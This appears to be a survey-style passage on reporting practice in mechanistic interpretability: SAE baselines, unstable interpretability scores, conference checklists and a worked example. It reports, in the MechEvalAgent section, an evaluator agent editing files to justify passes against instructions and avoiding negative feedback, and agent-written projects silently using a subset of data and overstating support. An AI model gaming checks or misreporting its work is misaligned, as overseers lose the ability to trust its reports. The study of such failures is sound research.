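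The researchers decided in advance to keep the paper's title only if the SAE significantly beat the random dictionary in at least 12 of 16 comparisons. If the difference between them was within the noise in at least 8, they would credit the method's success to giving rare features more weight. However, this baseline was easier to beat than one with a frozen decoder, because its encoder was also random and 11% of its features were never active on a sample of text.

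A random baseline can also show that a measure is useless. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which predicts the results of clinical trials, compared SAE features with single neurons and random directions. A language model wrote passages to fit each feature's name, and the researchers counted how often the feature was strongly active on them. This measure didn't separate the three kinds, so they also tested each feature on passages written for a different feature's name. Neurons and random directions were strongly active on 36% to 66% of these passages, compared with 2% to 4% for SAE features. They had matched the SAE features on the first measure because they were often active whether or not the text fit their names.

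### Interpretability scores that change with the examples

Automated interpretability scores depend on choices that have nothing to do with the SAE. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much by scoring the same features repeatedly while changing one choice at a time. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and four kinds of score:

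- Simulation: a language model predicts from the description how active the feature is on each token.
- Detection: the model judges which passages activate the feature.
- Fuzzing: the model judges whether marked tokens fit the description.
- Purity: the model rates how well passages fit the concept, and the score is high if the feature is most active on the passages that fit.

They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

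ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

An ICC of 1 means that each feature gets the same score every time. An ICC near 0 means that one score says almost nothing about what the feature would score next time. These are the values for Pythia-160M:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which activating examples the researchers drew | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
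| The collection of text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| The model that wrote the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| The wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Simulation and purity scores for single features changed so much when new examples were drawn from the same text that they were almost meaningless. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Scores also disagreed between two collections of general web text. A score can legitimately differ between collections, for example because a feature responds only to code, but that explanation is less convincing when both collections are general web text.

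Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that these choices account for more of the variance than the SAE's design does. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the draw accounted for 59% and the design for less than 7%. This is a serious problem for claims about single features, but less so for average scores, because errors in single features partly cancel out. Across Chanin's five runs of an interpretability benchmark, the average scores had a standard deviation of only 0.004.

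A factor that explains a small share of the variance can still produce a clear difference in averages. On Pythia-160M, the largest gap between two SAE designs was 0.44 standard deviations, in simulation score. If each SAE contributed about 250 features, the study's target, that gap would be nearly five times its standard error of about 0.09. Comparing averages from different papers is riskier, because the average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 when only the text collection changed.

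Korznikov and colleagues used the same procedure for all their SAEs, so a difference in procedure can't explain the gap between 0.87 and 0.90. Their examples of readable features from random SAEs are weaker evidence, because they chose them from the highest scorers among 200 features, and high scorers on one draw may score much lower on the next.

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with new draws and reporting the ICC or the overlap between the top features. They treat an ICC below 0.5 as a warning. Authors should also report the text collection, how they selected examples, the number of draws and the model that wrote the descriptions.

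### A results table with a random row

*TRAIL-UKB* (Antal, Csutora and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of reporting a random baseline in the same table as the main result. The researchers trained a small transformer on 5.1 million diagnoses from 502,383 people in the UK Biobank, a large health database. They trained SAEs on the transformer and searched for a simple rule that predicts when each feature is active. One rule was that the event is a reflux diagnosis and the patient also has gastritis.

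They scored each rule with a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for chance. They ran the same analysis on four other ways of dividing up the activations. The table below combines results from two of their tables and shows median rule scores under two weightings.

| Representation | Active features per position | Unexplained variance | Rule score, original weights | Rule score, rescaled weights | Context selectivity |
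|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 18.3 | 0.002 | 0.725 | 0.699 | 0.214 |
| Single coordinates | 14.0 | 0.809 | 0.862 | 0.751 | 0.467 |
| Principal components | 14.1 | 0.786 | 0.646 | 0.636 | 0.126 |
| Random directions | 14.0 | 0.672 | 0.578 | 0.220 | 0.435 |
| Another learned dictionary | 14.0 | 0.075 | 0.638 | 0.300 | 0.414 |

The scores in the random row depend heavily on how positions are weighted. The original score weighted each active position in proportion to the feature's activation there and gave every inactive position a weight of 1, so features with larger activations could get higher scores for the same rule. Suppose a feature is active at 100 of 10,000 positions, and a rule finds 50 of them but also picks out 100 inactive positions. The score is 0.40 if every position counts equally. Under the original weighting, it rises to 0.62 if the activation is 10 at every active position.

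Antal and colleagues corrected this by dividing each feature's activations by their average. The SAE's score hardly changed, but the random directions' score fell from 0.578 to 0.220. A reader who saw only the SAE's scores would think the weighting made little difference, and wouldn't know that random directions came within 0.15 of the SAE with the original weights.

The results in the other columns limit what the paper can claim for SAEs. Random directions scored twice as high as the SAE on context selectivity, which measures how far a feature depends on things like age and date beyond what the diagnoses alone would predict. Single coordinates had simpler rules than SAE features. The SAE's clearest advantage is that it reconstructs the activations almost perfectly while keeping few features active, but this comparison is slightly uneven because the SAE had about 18 active features per position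 and the others had 14.

### Claims that need an SAE comparison

Many papers on directions, probes and circuits don't include an SAE, and whether that is a weakness depends on the claim.

| Claim | Comparison it needs | Is an SAE needed? |
|---|---|---|
| This component is necessary for the behaviour on these prompts | The same edit to matched components or directions | No |
| These activations contain the information | Random networks or control labels | No |
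| Our method finds features better | Rival methods on the same task | Yes |
| Only our method finds this feature | A search with other methods | Yes |
| The network doesn't represent this concept | Several methods that could have found it | Usually |

Wang and colleagues didn't need an SAE to show that knocking out certain attention heads changes the model's choice between "Mary" and "John". An SAE might describe in more detail what those heads write, but it couldn't change the measured effect. Tan and colleagues could likewise show that a steering vector pushes some prompts the wrong way without testing whether SAE features do the same. They would need that comparison to claim that their vectors are the most reliable way to steer.

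Eftekharizadeh did not go as far as claiming that a model's explanation made no use of the expert's suggestion. To support that negative claim, a researcher would have to look for the suggestion in other ways, and an SAE would be an obvious one.

### How demanding an SAE baseline is

SAEs have often lost to simpler methods, so beating an SAE may not prove much. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested probes with little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. According to Chanin's summary, SAE probes did worse than plain logistic regression when data was scarce, when labels were wrong, and when the test data differed.

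In *AxBench* (2025), a comparison of steering methods, SAE features did worse than simply prompting the model and worse than a difference in means, which is calculated much like a CAA vector. Chanin notes that researchers at Google DeepMind reported similarly disappointing results on a safety-related probing task.

More recently, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that *AxBench* underestimated SAEs. When they used labelled examples to choose and name the features, SAE steering came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters. An SAE baseline's performance therefore depends heavily on how researchers choose the feature. If a new method learns from 100 labelled examples and the SAE feature comes from a search of automatic labels, the new method may do better because it had more information. Choosing the SAE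 feature with the same 100 examples would be fairer.

The original activations remain a hard baseline to beat for prediction. Antal and colleagues predicted which patients with depression had a prescription history suggesting that treatment wasn't working. The classifier built on SAE features had an average precision of 0.124, compared with 0.127 for the original activations, 0.111 for hand-made summaries of medical history and about 0.06 for guessing. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the SAE made the classifier easier to inspect with little or no measurable loss of accuracy, but it didn't improve prediction.

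A paper that claims its method is the best should therefore compare it with simple baselines as well as an SAE. These could be prompting and a difference in means for steering, or logistic regression on the original activations for prediction. If the only comparison is with an SAE, readers can't tell whether the new method is strong or the SAE was weak.

The compute needed for an SAE baseline varies. Gemma-2-2B already has public SAEs, so authors who work on it have little reason to leave the comparison out. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end GPU to train each SAE, which is manageable for one layer but adds up to a lot of compute for every layer of a large model. Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest that a small training set may be enough for a probing baseline, though not for claims about which features exist.

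### Stating the missing comparison

A stated limitation is most useful when it names the missing comparison, the reason it is missing and the claim that this weakens. Van der Ben and colleagues write that "including more metrics can provide a more robust evaluation", which is true of almost any study and gives a reader nothing to check. Their limitations section is more helpful where they report using one scoring model and one layer of each network, and call variation in these "additional axes of instability we did not study". A reader then knows that another scoring model could change the results.

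Antal and colleagues describe their random baseline even better. They explain that they set the number of active features to match an earlier SAE and kept that setting after retraining one layer, and they say that the comparisons "do not establish superiority at equal sparsity". The claim that the SAE is better than the alternatives is weaker without a comparison at equal numbers of active features.

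*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) also states the limits of its null model. The researchers paired features from SAEs trained with different random seeds and tested whether deleting one feature had the same effect as deleting its partner. In three settings, 54, 230 and 356 of 512 pairs passed. When they shuffled the partners, none of 4,608 pairs did. They note that this control "isolates no effect of decoder learning", because they shuffled only the pairing and kept the trained SAEs. Without that note, a reader could easily take 0 of 4,608 as proof that the trained features beat random ones.

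Korznikov and colleagues left out transcoders, which are related to SAEs but predict a component's output from its input. Their baselines would work for transcoders too, but they write that they "have not run those experiments and do not claim numerical gaps transfer". A paper that leaves out an SAE baseline should disclose the omission in roughly this way.

Suppose researchers find a direction for refusal and compare the effect of erasing it with that of erasing matched random directions. A specific limitation would be: "We did not compare our direction with SAE features, because no public SAE exists for this layer and we could not afford to train one. Our results show that erasing this direction reduces refusals more than erasing matched random directions does, but not that our method finds better directions than an SAE would." This is more useful than the vague "Future work could compare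 our approach with other interpretability methods", because a reviewer can check whether a public SAE exists and can ask for a change to the abstract if it uses the word "better".

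## What reviewers find when they have the code and data

A reviewer needs the code and data to check whether a reported average covers all the test items that a paper describes. This takes longer than checking whether a public SAE exists for a layer, which can be done in minutes. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) measured what such checks uncover. They built MechEvalAgent, an automated evaluator that reads an interpretability project, runs its code and fills in a checklist, and compared its answers with those of human experts.

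### Thirty projects and a checklist

Bai and colleagues evaluated three groups of ten projects. In the first group, an AI agent (a language model that writes and runs code with little supervision) was given a goal and a hypothesis and tried to replicate known results, such as the Mary and John circuit. In the second, the agent worked on open questions, such as how a model detects sarcasm or a question it can't answer from the text. The third group was code that human researchers had released with their papers, including a method for locating and editing facts in GPT models.

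The checklist has 23 pass-or-fail items. Nine concern coherence, for example whether the results support the conclusions, whether the code follows the plan, and whether the main results have error bars or significance tests. Four of these nine are about whether the agent followed its instructions, so they don't apply to the human projects. Eleven items cover reproducibility, such as whether the code runs, whether it calculates what the authors describe, and whether a new run gives the same numbers to within 5%. The last three cover generalisability, and each needs only one successful example on a new model, a new input or a similar task to pass.

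The evaluator runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One part of the evaluator repeats the experiments from the plan and the code without seeing the report, so that it can't copy the reported numbers. Another part compares the new results with the reported ones. Bai and colleagues ran the evaluator three times on each project and counted an item as failed if any run failed it.

### How many projects failed

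By this rule, 28 of the 30 projects (93.3%) had at least one reproducibility failure, 24 (80%) had at least one coherence failure, and three (10%) had a generalisability failure. The table lists some of the individual items and how many projects failed each one.

| Item | Group | Projects that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Main results have error bars or significance tests | Coherence | 24 |
| Every block of code runs without error | Reproducibility | 22 |
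| The code correctly calculates what the authors describe | Reproducibility | 20 |
| No block repeats another | Reproducibility | 19 |
| New numbers are within 5% of the originals | Reproducibility | 11 |
| The code carries out the whole plan | Coherence | 7 |
| The authors justify key choices and conclusions | Coherence | 7 |
| The replication supports the same conclusions | Reproducibility | 1 |

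Although 28 projects failed at least one reproducibility item, the replication led to a different conclusion in only one. Many of the failures concern the quality of the code. A block that crashes seems to count as a failure even if the agent fixed the problem in a later block, as agents often did. The 20 projects whose code didn't correctly calculate what the authors described are more worrying, because this item covers mistakes in metrics, patching and data handling.

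Every project that failed on coherence failed the coherence item on error bars, since 24 projects failed that item and 24 failed at least one coherence item. These were all 20 of the agent's projects and four of the ten human ones, so the coherence failure rate for human research was 40%, half the overall rate.

### Failures that involve test items

One of the agent's projects studied how a model completes acronyms such as "CEO". The agent judged its circuit by the correlation between logits, which it reported as 0.66. The human expert who reviewed the project found nothing wrong, but the evaluator got 0.72, and a similar discrepancy appeared in all three of its runs. The agent's code had used only the first 20 examples, but its report didn't mention this. The evaluator had followed the written instructions and used the whole data set.

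The circuit scored higher on the full data set, so the agent hadn't picked 20 examples that inflated the result. The gap may also be due to chance. If the correlation is computed across examples, a value of 0.66 from 20 examples has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.31 to 0.85, which easily includes 0.72. Readers could have judged the score's uncertainty from an error bar, but they needed the code to learn that it came from 20 examples.

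In other projects, the evaluator learned only when it tried to reproduce the results that the authors had selected data by unstated criteria. It also found validation code that checked whether an answer appeared in a list rather than whether it was valid for the task. Human experts caught an error of this type that the evaluator missed. In a project on multilingual instructions, the agent reported a neuron's support value of +0.13 as if it were an average over the full task, but the value came from translation alone.

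In two other cases, the agent ran a comparison and then ignored the result. In its replication of the Mary and John circuit, the agent concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. But in its own test the circuit achieved −4.2% of the baseline logit difference, which means it gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit on average. Wang and colleagues' circuit had scored 87% on a similar measure. In the project on unanswerable questions, knocking out the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of knocking out random components. The agent had included the right null model, but the result contradicted its claim that the circuit was important.

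The human projects had missing or broken files. One paper on removing concepts from language models reported results from probes and adversarial attacks, but its repository had no code for either. Another repository contained a notebook that wouldn't open because of a missing bracket.

### What running the code adds

Bai and colleagues also tested two restricted versions of the evaluator. One could read the code but not run it, and the other could read only the final report. The table shows how often each version gave the same answer as the human expert.

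| Evaluator | Coherence | Reproducibility | Generalisability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and runs the code | 89.3% | 80.6% | 81.1% |
| Reads the code | not tested | 57.2% | 20.0% |
| Reads the report only | 84.7% | 26.4% | 24.4% |

For coherence, reading the report was nearly as good as having everything. This makes sense for an item like error bars, which are either in the report or not. The large drops are in the other two columns. Generalisability dropped partly because the checklist requires a successful example on a new model or input, which an evaluator can't produce without running code. The version that only read the code failed 87% to 90% of projects on each generalisability item, while the full evaluator failed 3% to 10%. The comparison therefore shows that many of the checklist's questions require running code, but it's weaker evidence about how many flaws a careful reader would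 miss.

The full evaluator found 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found, plus 51 that they didn't. It also corrected an expert who had criticised the agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without justification. In the code, the switch happened only when the first model failed to load.

The experts spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project, from 1.0 hour for replications to 3.35 hours for human repositories. The evaluator usually took under 30 minutes for the agent's projects and about an hour for the human ones.

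### Problems with the study

The evaluator found 67 of the 87 reproducibility failures that the experts recorded (77%). This is a better measure of its performance than its 80.6% agreement rate with the experts. They recorded an average of only 1.4 failures per project, out of 10 or 11 applicable items, so an evaluator that passed every project on every item would have matched their ratings about 86% of the time while finding no failures.

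The number of extra failures is also uncertain. Bai and colleagues' summary gives 51, but their breakdown by category implies 68, possibly because one total counts a single run and the other counts all three. Some of the extra failures are minor matters of tidiness. The evaluator and the experts disagreed about 20 times on whether code was redundant (they agreed only 30% to 40% of the time), mostly because the evaluator objected to copied blocks and the experts didn't.

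Counting an item as failed when any of three runs fails it makes false alarms more likely. If the runs were independent and each wrongly failed a sound item 5% of the time, this rule would fail that item 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). Requiring two failures out of three would reduce this to 0.7%. When Bai and colleagues used that majority rule, more items passed and overall agreement with the experts rose to 89.4%. The failure rate on error bars stayed at 80%, so that result doesn't depend on which of the two rules is used.

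The three experts were authors of the paper, so they had a stake in the result. On average, they rated the evaluator's explanations at 4.7 or higher out of 5. Only one expert reviewed each project, so there's no way to know how often two experts would agree. That makes it hard to say whether the evaluator disagreed with the experts more than another person would have.

An AI agent produced two-thirds of the sample, so the overall rates are weak evidence about published research. The pass rates per item were fairly similar across the groups, at 78.9% for human repositories and about 75% for both kinds of agent project, but the results for error bars were very different. Ten human repositories are too few for a precise estimate, and all ten had public code, so the findings don't cover papers that release no code.

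In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this, and Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access. It also occasionally changed code it was supposed to copy exactly, and it tended not to give negative feedback. Coding agents have improved since early 2026, so the reported error rate and speed may be out of date.

### A workshop with 801 submissions

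Few reviewers have 2.2 hours to check code, and the number of papers is rising quickly. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 for its 2026 edition at ICML, a major machine learning conference. In *An analysis of AI-generated content* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026), the workshop's program chairs describe reading some abstracts three times without understanding the claims.

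The chairs screened abstracts for AI-generated writing and bibliographies for invented references. They then read every flagged paper and rejected 59 before review, all for incomprehensible abstracts or blatantly fabricated citations. Checking the code of the remaining 742 papers once, at 2.2 hours each, would take about 1,600 hours.

Arditi and colleagues also used Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, to check every review and all 801 submissions, including the 59 they had rejected. Over 90% of the papers chosen as spotlights had less than a quarter of their text flagged, and rejected papers had the most flagged text. Single-author papers also tended to have more flagged text, and their share of submissions rose from 9% to 24% in two years. Pangram flagged at least one passage in half of the reviews and the full text of 17% of the reviews.

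Reviews that the detector classified as AI-generated gave heavily AI-generated papers an average score of 3.82, while human-written reviews gave them 3.08. For 24 of these papers that had both kinds of review, the AI-generated reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher on average. Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers, but not for differences between reviewers who use AI and those who don't.

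As Arditi and colleagues point out, Pangram measures only writing style. It would flag a paper about a careful experiment if a model wrote the text, but miss a human-written paper that doesn't mention that its code uses 20 examples. Reviewers who rely on AI also seem to be more generous to AI-written papers, so a high score from such a review is poor evidence that anyone examined the experiments.

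### What workshops and conferences ask for

In *Reminder* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's organisers "strongly encourage" authors submitting to the 2025 edition to release code, models and data. They add that reviewers will assess reproducibility and that the workshop won't accept work that plays down or omits significant limitations. In *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), they invite work at any stage, including unpublished work.

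NeurIPS has the most detailed requirements of the main conferences. It rejects papers that don't include a checklist (NeurIPS, 2026). One item on the checklist is whether the paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance. To answer yes, authors need error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests at least for the experiments behind their main claims. NeurIPS also asks them to state which source of variation the error bars capture and whether the bars show the standard deviation or the standard error. With this information, readers won't confuse the spread of the items with the uncertainty of the mean.

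But authors can answer no and give a reason, such as the compute required, and NeurIPS generally doesn't reject papers for this. The same applies to code and data. Reviewers can't reject a paper for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution, but authors must provide some reasonable way to reproduce the results. An error bar over training runs would satisfy the checklist even if the result varied greatly between prompts, and the checklist has no question about null models.

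NeurIPS (2026) has stricter rules for its evaluations and data sets track. Authors must make new data sets available to reviewers at submission, and must also submit code if their main contribution is a reusable tool. Other papers in the track can omit code, but their authors have to explain why, and reviewers judge whether they can assess the claims without it. An interpretability paper would normally go to the main track, where these rules don't apply.

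ICML (2026) asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the experiments are well designed. Its review form has no separate question about error bars, code or data, though the descriptions of the overall scores mention reproducibility. ICML also tells reviewers to reward authors who are open about limitations.

NeurIPS and ICML reviewers can skip the supplementary material. NeurIPS describes the appendix as "optional reading" and limits the main text to nine pages, so a table of results for every item will probably go in the appendix. Reviewers also may not be able to use a tool like MechEvalAgent. NeurIPS bans language models and AI agents from reviewing in the evaluations and data sets track. ICML assigns each main-track reviewer either a policy that forbids language models or one that allows them for understanding the paper and polishing the review.

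The clearest request for null models comes from a smaller venue. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) announces a special track for papers that reproduce established interpretability results, and encourages random baselines, effect sizes and tests on other data sets. The organisers cite the problem that some methods give plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. NeurIPS has also made reproducibility studies an official track in 2026, according to its *MLRC 2026* (2026), for papers that the journal TMLR has already accepted. Both tracks are for people checking earlier findings, so they don't require the original authors to make checking easier.

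### What a reviewer can check without the files

A reviewer with only the paper can see whether the authors followed each of the four practices, but often can't tell whether they did so correctly.

| Practice | What the paper shows | What needs files |
|---|---|---|
| Results for each item | Whether there is a plot of all the items or a measure of spread | Whether the plot includes every item, and whether the numbers are right |
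| The full set of items | How many items there were, and the rule for excluding any | The items themselves, and whether the code used all of them |
| Null models | Which null the authors chose, how many draws they made and how it scored | Whether the null went through the same analysis, and whether its edits were the same size |
| Comparisons not run | The authors' statement, and whether their claims go beyond it | Whether the code contains a comparison that they left out |

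Publishing the items is the only practice that needs files by definition. For the other three, a reviewer can start by reading the abstract and main results and asking for what is missing, such as a null model. A short paper can even print all its items, although 300 prompts would take up much of the nine pages.

Reviewers can find some problems by reading the code without running it. In the acronym project, a reviewer could have found the problem by reading the line that selects the first 20 examples. Running the code helped because the evaluator got a different number and so had a reason to look for that line. Reading is also safer, since a stranger's code may contain security vulnerabilities, and NeurIPS recommends running submissions in an isolated environment.

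Released files are least useful for finding comparisons that authors ran but didn't report, because authors can delete the code for those comparisons before releasing the rest. The NeurIPS checklist partly addresses this by asking authors to disclose whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments, for instance on preliminary or failed ones. If authors answer honestly, a reviewer would learn that other experiments existed, but not what they tested or how they came out.

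## Writing a report that can be checked: a worked example and the proposed rules

Authors can make many of these checks quick by printing a few more numbers and releasing one extra file. The example below shows how. Its network, attention head and numbers are all invented.

### The claim and the results table

Researchers suspect that one head, which they call head H, helps a network with 384 heads do the Mary and John task. They write ten templates and make 20 items from each. For every item, they replace head H's output with its output on the altered prompt and record how far the logit difference falls. A positive effect means that the head was supporting the right name. They state their claim in one sentence:

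> On average over these 200 prompts, replacing head H's output with its output on the altered prompt lowers the logit difference by 0.40, more than the same replacement does for any of 39 comparable heads.

An abstract might shorten this to "the network needs head H to choose the right name". The long version is better because it includes the measurement, the prompts and the comparison.

| Result | Value |
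|---|---|
| Items and templates | 200 items, 10 templates |
| Full network's mean logit difference | 3.20 |
| Mean effect of replacing head H | 0.40 |
| 95% interval, with templates as the units | −0.25 to 1.05 |
| Median effect | 0.15 |
| Items with a reversed effect | 64 of 200 (32%) |
| Matched null (39 other heads) | mean 0.04, highest 0.22 |
| p | 0.025 |
| Null's mean effect relative to head H's | 10% |

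To get the interval, the researchers average the effects within each template and treat the ten averages as ten measurements. The averages have a standard deviation of 0.92, so the standard error is 0.92/√10 = 0.29. With ten measurements, the t-distribution gives a margin of 2.26 standard errors, or 0.65. If the researchers had treated all 200 items as independent, the interval would have been 0.27 to 0.53. Results within each template are so similar that, by the design effect, the 200 items carry about as much information as 11 independent ones.

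The clustered formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a slightly narrower interval, −0.14 to 0.94. It starts from the ordinary squared standard error and adds a term for every pair of items in the same template. The wider interval is safer with only ten templates, because *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* found in simulations that clustered intervals also miss the true value too often when there is little data. A third option is a mixed model, which fits all the scores together and estimates how much templates vary. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that this model uses one pooled estimate of the variation, which is only approximate if items are much more alike in some groups than in others.

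The 39 null heads are those whose replacement changes the residual stream about as much as replacing head H does. None had an effect of 0.40 or more, so p = 1/40 = 0.025. Some null heads may also take part in the task, which would make the comparison stricter.

### The plot, the item file and the limitations

The plot has one row per template and one dot per item, with the effect on the horizontal axis and a vertical line at zero. A short bar marks each template's mean, and a grey band shows the range of the null heads' means for that template. In nine rows, most of the dots lie between −0.5 and 0.7. In the row for template T7, they lie between about 2 and 4. If the researchers had put all 200 dots in one row, readers would have seen a separate cluster of 20 but not that it came from a single template.

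The item file has one row per item. Here are three rows:

| Item | Prompt | Name that gives in the altered prompt | Full network | Head H replaced | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1-03 | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | 3.41 | 3.29 | 0.12 |
| T4-11 | While Lucy and Mark were at the park, Mark handed a ball to | Lucy | 2.95 | 3.07 | −0.12 |
| T7-07 | Anna and Peter had lunch. Later, Peter gave a book to | Anna | 3.30 | 0.21 | 3.09 |

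The real file would give each altered prompt in full. It also lists 12 items that the researchers excluded before taking any measurements, because the network splits one of the names into several tokens. A second file gives the effect of each null head on each item.

The limitations paragraph has five sentences:

> We studied one network and wrote the ten templates ourselves. The interval includes zero, so we make no claim about other templates. We replaced activations with ones from a single altered prompt. Averages over many prompts could give a different effect size, but we did not try them. Other heads may compensate when we replace head H, so a small effect does not show that the head is inactive. We did not compare head H with SAE features, so we do not claim that a single head is the best unit for describing this behaviour.

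Each sentence names something a reviewer can ask about. The last sentence addresses the missing SAE baseline by limiting the claim, which is enough here because the claim is about one head.

### How a reviewer finds the template

The reviewer sees in the results table that the mean is almost three times the median, so a minority of items must have very large effects. The interval is also about five times as wide as it would be for independent items, so the items with large effects probably come from the same few templates.

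Sorting the item file by template confirms this. T7 has a mean effect of 3.00, while the other nine templates have means between 0 and 0.20. T7 therefore accounts for 75% of the total effect with 10% of the items. The reviewer then leaves out one template at a time. Leaving out T7 lowers the mean to 0.11, while leaving out any other template gives a mean between 0.42 and 0.44. Economists use the same check for data grouped by school or village, and *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) describes software for it.

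| | All templates | Without T7 | T7 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Mean effect | 0.40 | 0.11 | 3.00 |
| 95% interval | −0.25 to 1.05 | 0.06 to 0.16 | not possible with one template |
| Null heads with at least as large an effect | 0 of 39 | 6 of 39 | 0 of 39 |
| p | 0.025 | 0.175 | 0.025 |

Without T7, the interval excludes zero, so head H probably supports the right name slightly in the other sentences. But the effect is only 3% of the network's logit difference, and six of the 39 null heads have an effect at least as large. The small effect is therefore consistent across templates but not specific to head H. The interval alone would not have shown that it isn't specific. The original p-value would not have shown it either, because T7 raised head H's average far above those of the null heads.

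Since the reviewer picked T7 for its large effect, the fair comparison is with each null head's strongest template. The highest of these values in the second file is 0.60, well below 3.00, so p is still 0.025.

The reviewer then reads the prompts. T7 is the only template with two sentences, so head H may carry information about names from one sentence to the next. T7 is also the only template with the word "Later". The reviewer asks for five new two-sentence templates without "Later" and five one-sentence templates with it. If only the two-sentence templates show a large effect, the paper can make a narrower and more interesting claim than its original one. If none of the new templates do, the paper should report the effect as a peculiarity of T7.

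The interval in the results table was already a warning sign. Suppose that one of ten equally large templates supplies a share s of the total effect. The mean divided by its standard error is then at most 9/(10s − 1), which it reaches when the other nine templates have equal means. The interval excludes zero only if this ratio exceeds 2.26, which is impossible if s is one half or more. But the interval can still exclude zero when one template supplies 45% of the effect, since the ratio can then reach 9/3.5 = 2.57. Reviewers should therefore sort the items by template even when the interval excludes zero.

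### What three proposals would add

The worked report leaves out several practices that researchers have recently proposed as standard. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that authors define their task before they give an explanation, by specifying the behaviour and the prompts, the questions the explanation must answer, the kinds of explanation they considered and how they measure error. They should then report uncertainty, comparisons with null models and the scope of the claim. The worked report does most of this, but it doesn't give what the paper calls the residual risk, the error that remains under the best explanation of the chosen kind.

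In the worked example, the simplest explanation is that replacing head H lowers the logit difference by 0.40, the average effect. When used to predict single items, this value is typically wrong by 0.92, more than twice the effect. Using one value for template T7 and another for the remaining templates reduces the typical error to 0.32. Reporting the 0.92 error would have shown readers that the average describes the items badly.

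Under the same workflow, authors should say whether other explanations fit equally well and, if so, report all of them. One appendix describes a small system with two pathways, each of which is enough to produce the behaviour. The usual faithfulness test can't show which pathway is the right explanation, and choosing the smaller one doesn't help because they are the same size. Intervening on single components separates the possible explanations. Authors don't have to use the paper's formal notation. They can still pick a task that suits their favourite explanation, but readers will be able to see that they did.

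Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, focus on causal words like "needed". They borrow a norm from economics, where authors making a causal claim state the assumptions that let them infer it from their data. Under their proposal, the abstract would state whether the claim is causal and name the method that supports it. The main text would number the assumptions and give the reasons and evidence for each. Authors would test at least one assumption or say what would count against it, and would explain how the conclusion changes if an assumption is false.

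One entry for head H might read: "We assume, but have not tested, that no other head takes over when we replace head H. If later heads favour the right name more strongly after the replacement, the assumption is false and 0.40 understates head H's role." This is more useful than the corresponding sentence in the limitations paragraph, because a reviewer can see from it which measurement to ask for and which way the error would go. *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly proposes, for science more widely, that each explanation of a mechanism come with a short "mechanism card" listing its assumptions.

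Lan and colleagues (ACL 2026) focus more on how the rules get written and revised. They want guidelines to set only minimal requirements, and researchers to debate and revise them on a public platform. The platform would also hold replications, negative results and comments on single plots, which are too small for a paper and tend to get lost in forum threads. As a precedent, they cite biology's minimum reporting standard for microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once.

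They illustrate an audit with an imagined study of a model that flags possible heart attacks from short descriptions of patients. The auditors reproduce the study's main plots and find nothing wrong with the prompts. But the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors use the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent", several components that had looked important have almost no effect or a negative one. The auditors therefore reject the causal claim even though they can reproduce the results.

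| Proposal | What it would add to the worked report | Whether it would have exposed T7 |
|---|---|---|
| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | The remaining error, and other explanations that fit | Probably, because the remaining error is so large |
| Lin and Liu | A numbered list of the assumptions behind "needed" | Only if the authors listed equal effects across templates as an assumption |
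| Lan and colleagues | A public place for the reviewer's finding, and rules that change in response | Only after somebody had looked |

Lan and colleagues already suggest testing findings on several prompt templates. The worked report does this, but its headline average still depends on one template. The reviewer found the problem by regrouping the item scores, which none of the three proposals clearly requires authors to publish. Lan and colleagues come closest, since their audits begin by collecting the prompts, code and model version. Their guideline could be extended to "test several templates and publish the result for each item".

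None of these proposals has become standard. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed established reporting practices among the field's needs and named hand-picked examples as a continuing problem.

### Lin and Liu's audits

Lin and Liu also tried to measure how often papers state their assumptions. One coder read ten papers on circuits, SAEs, probing and related methods. None had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Six discussed them partially and four didn't state them. Five papers used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without discussing what else the claim required. Lin and Liu call this validation-metric substitution. Three more papers did it partially. The remaining two avoided it, and both were critiques of existing methods.

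A second audit covered 30 papers and used two coders. Again, none had a dedicated section. Lin and Liu found the substitution in 19 papers when they settled disagreements in the papers' favour and in 26 when they settled them the other way.

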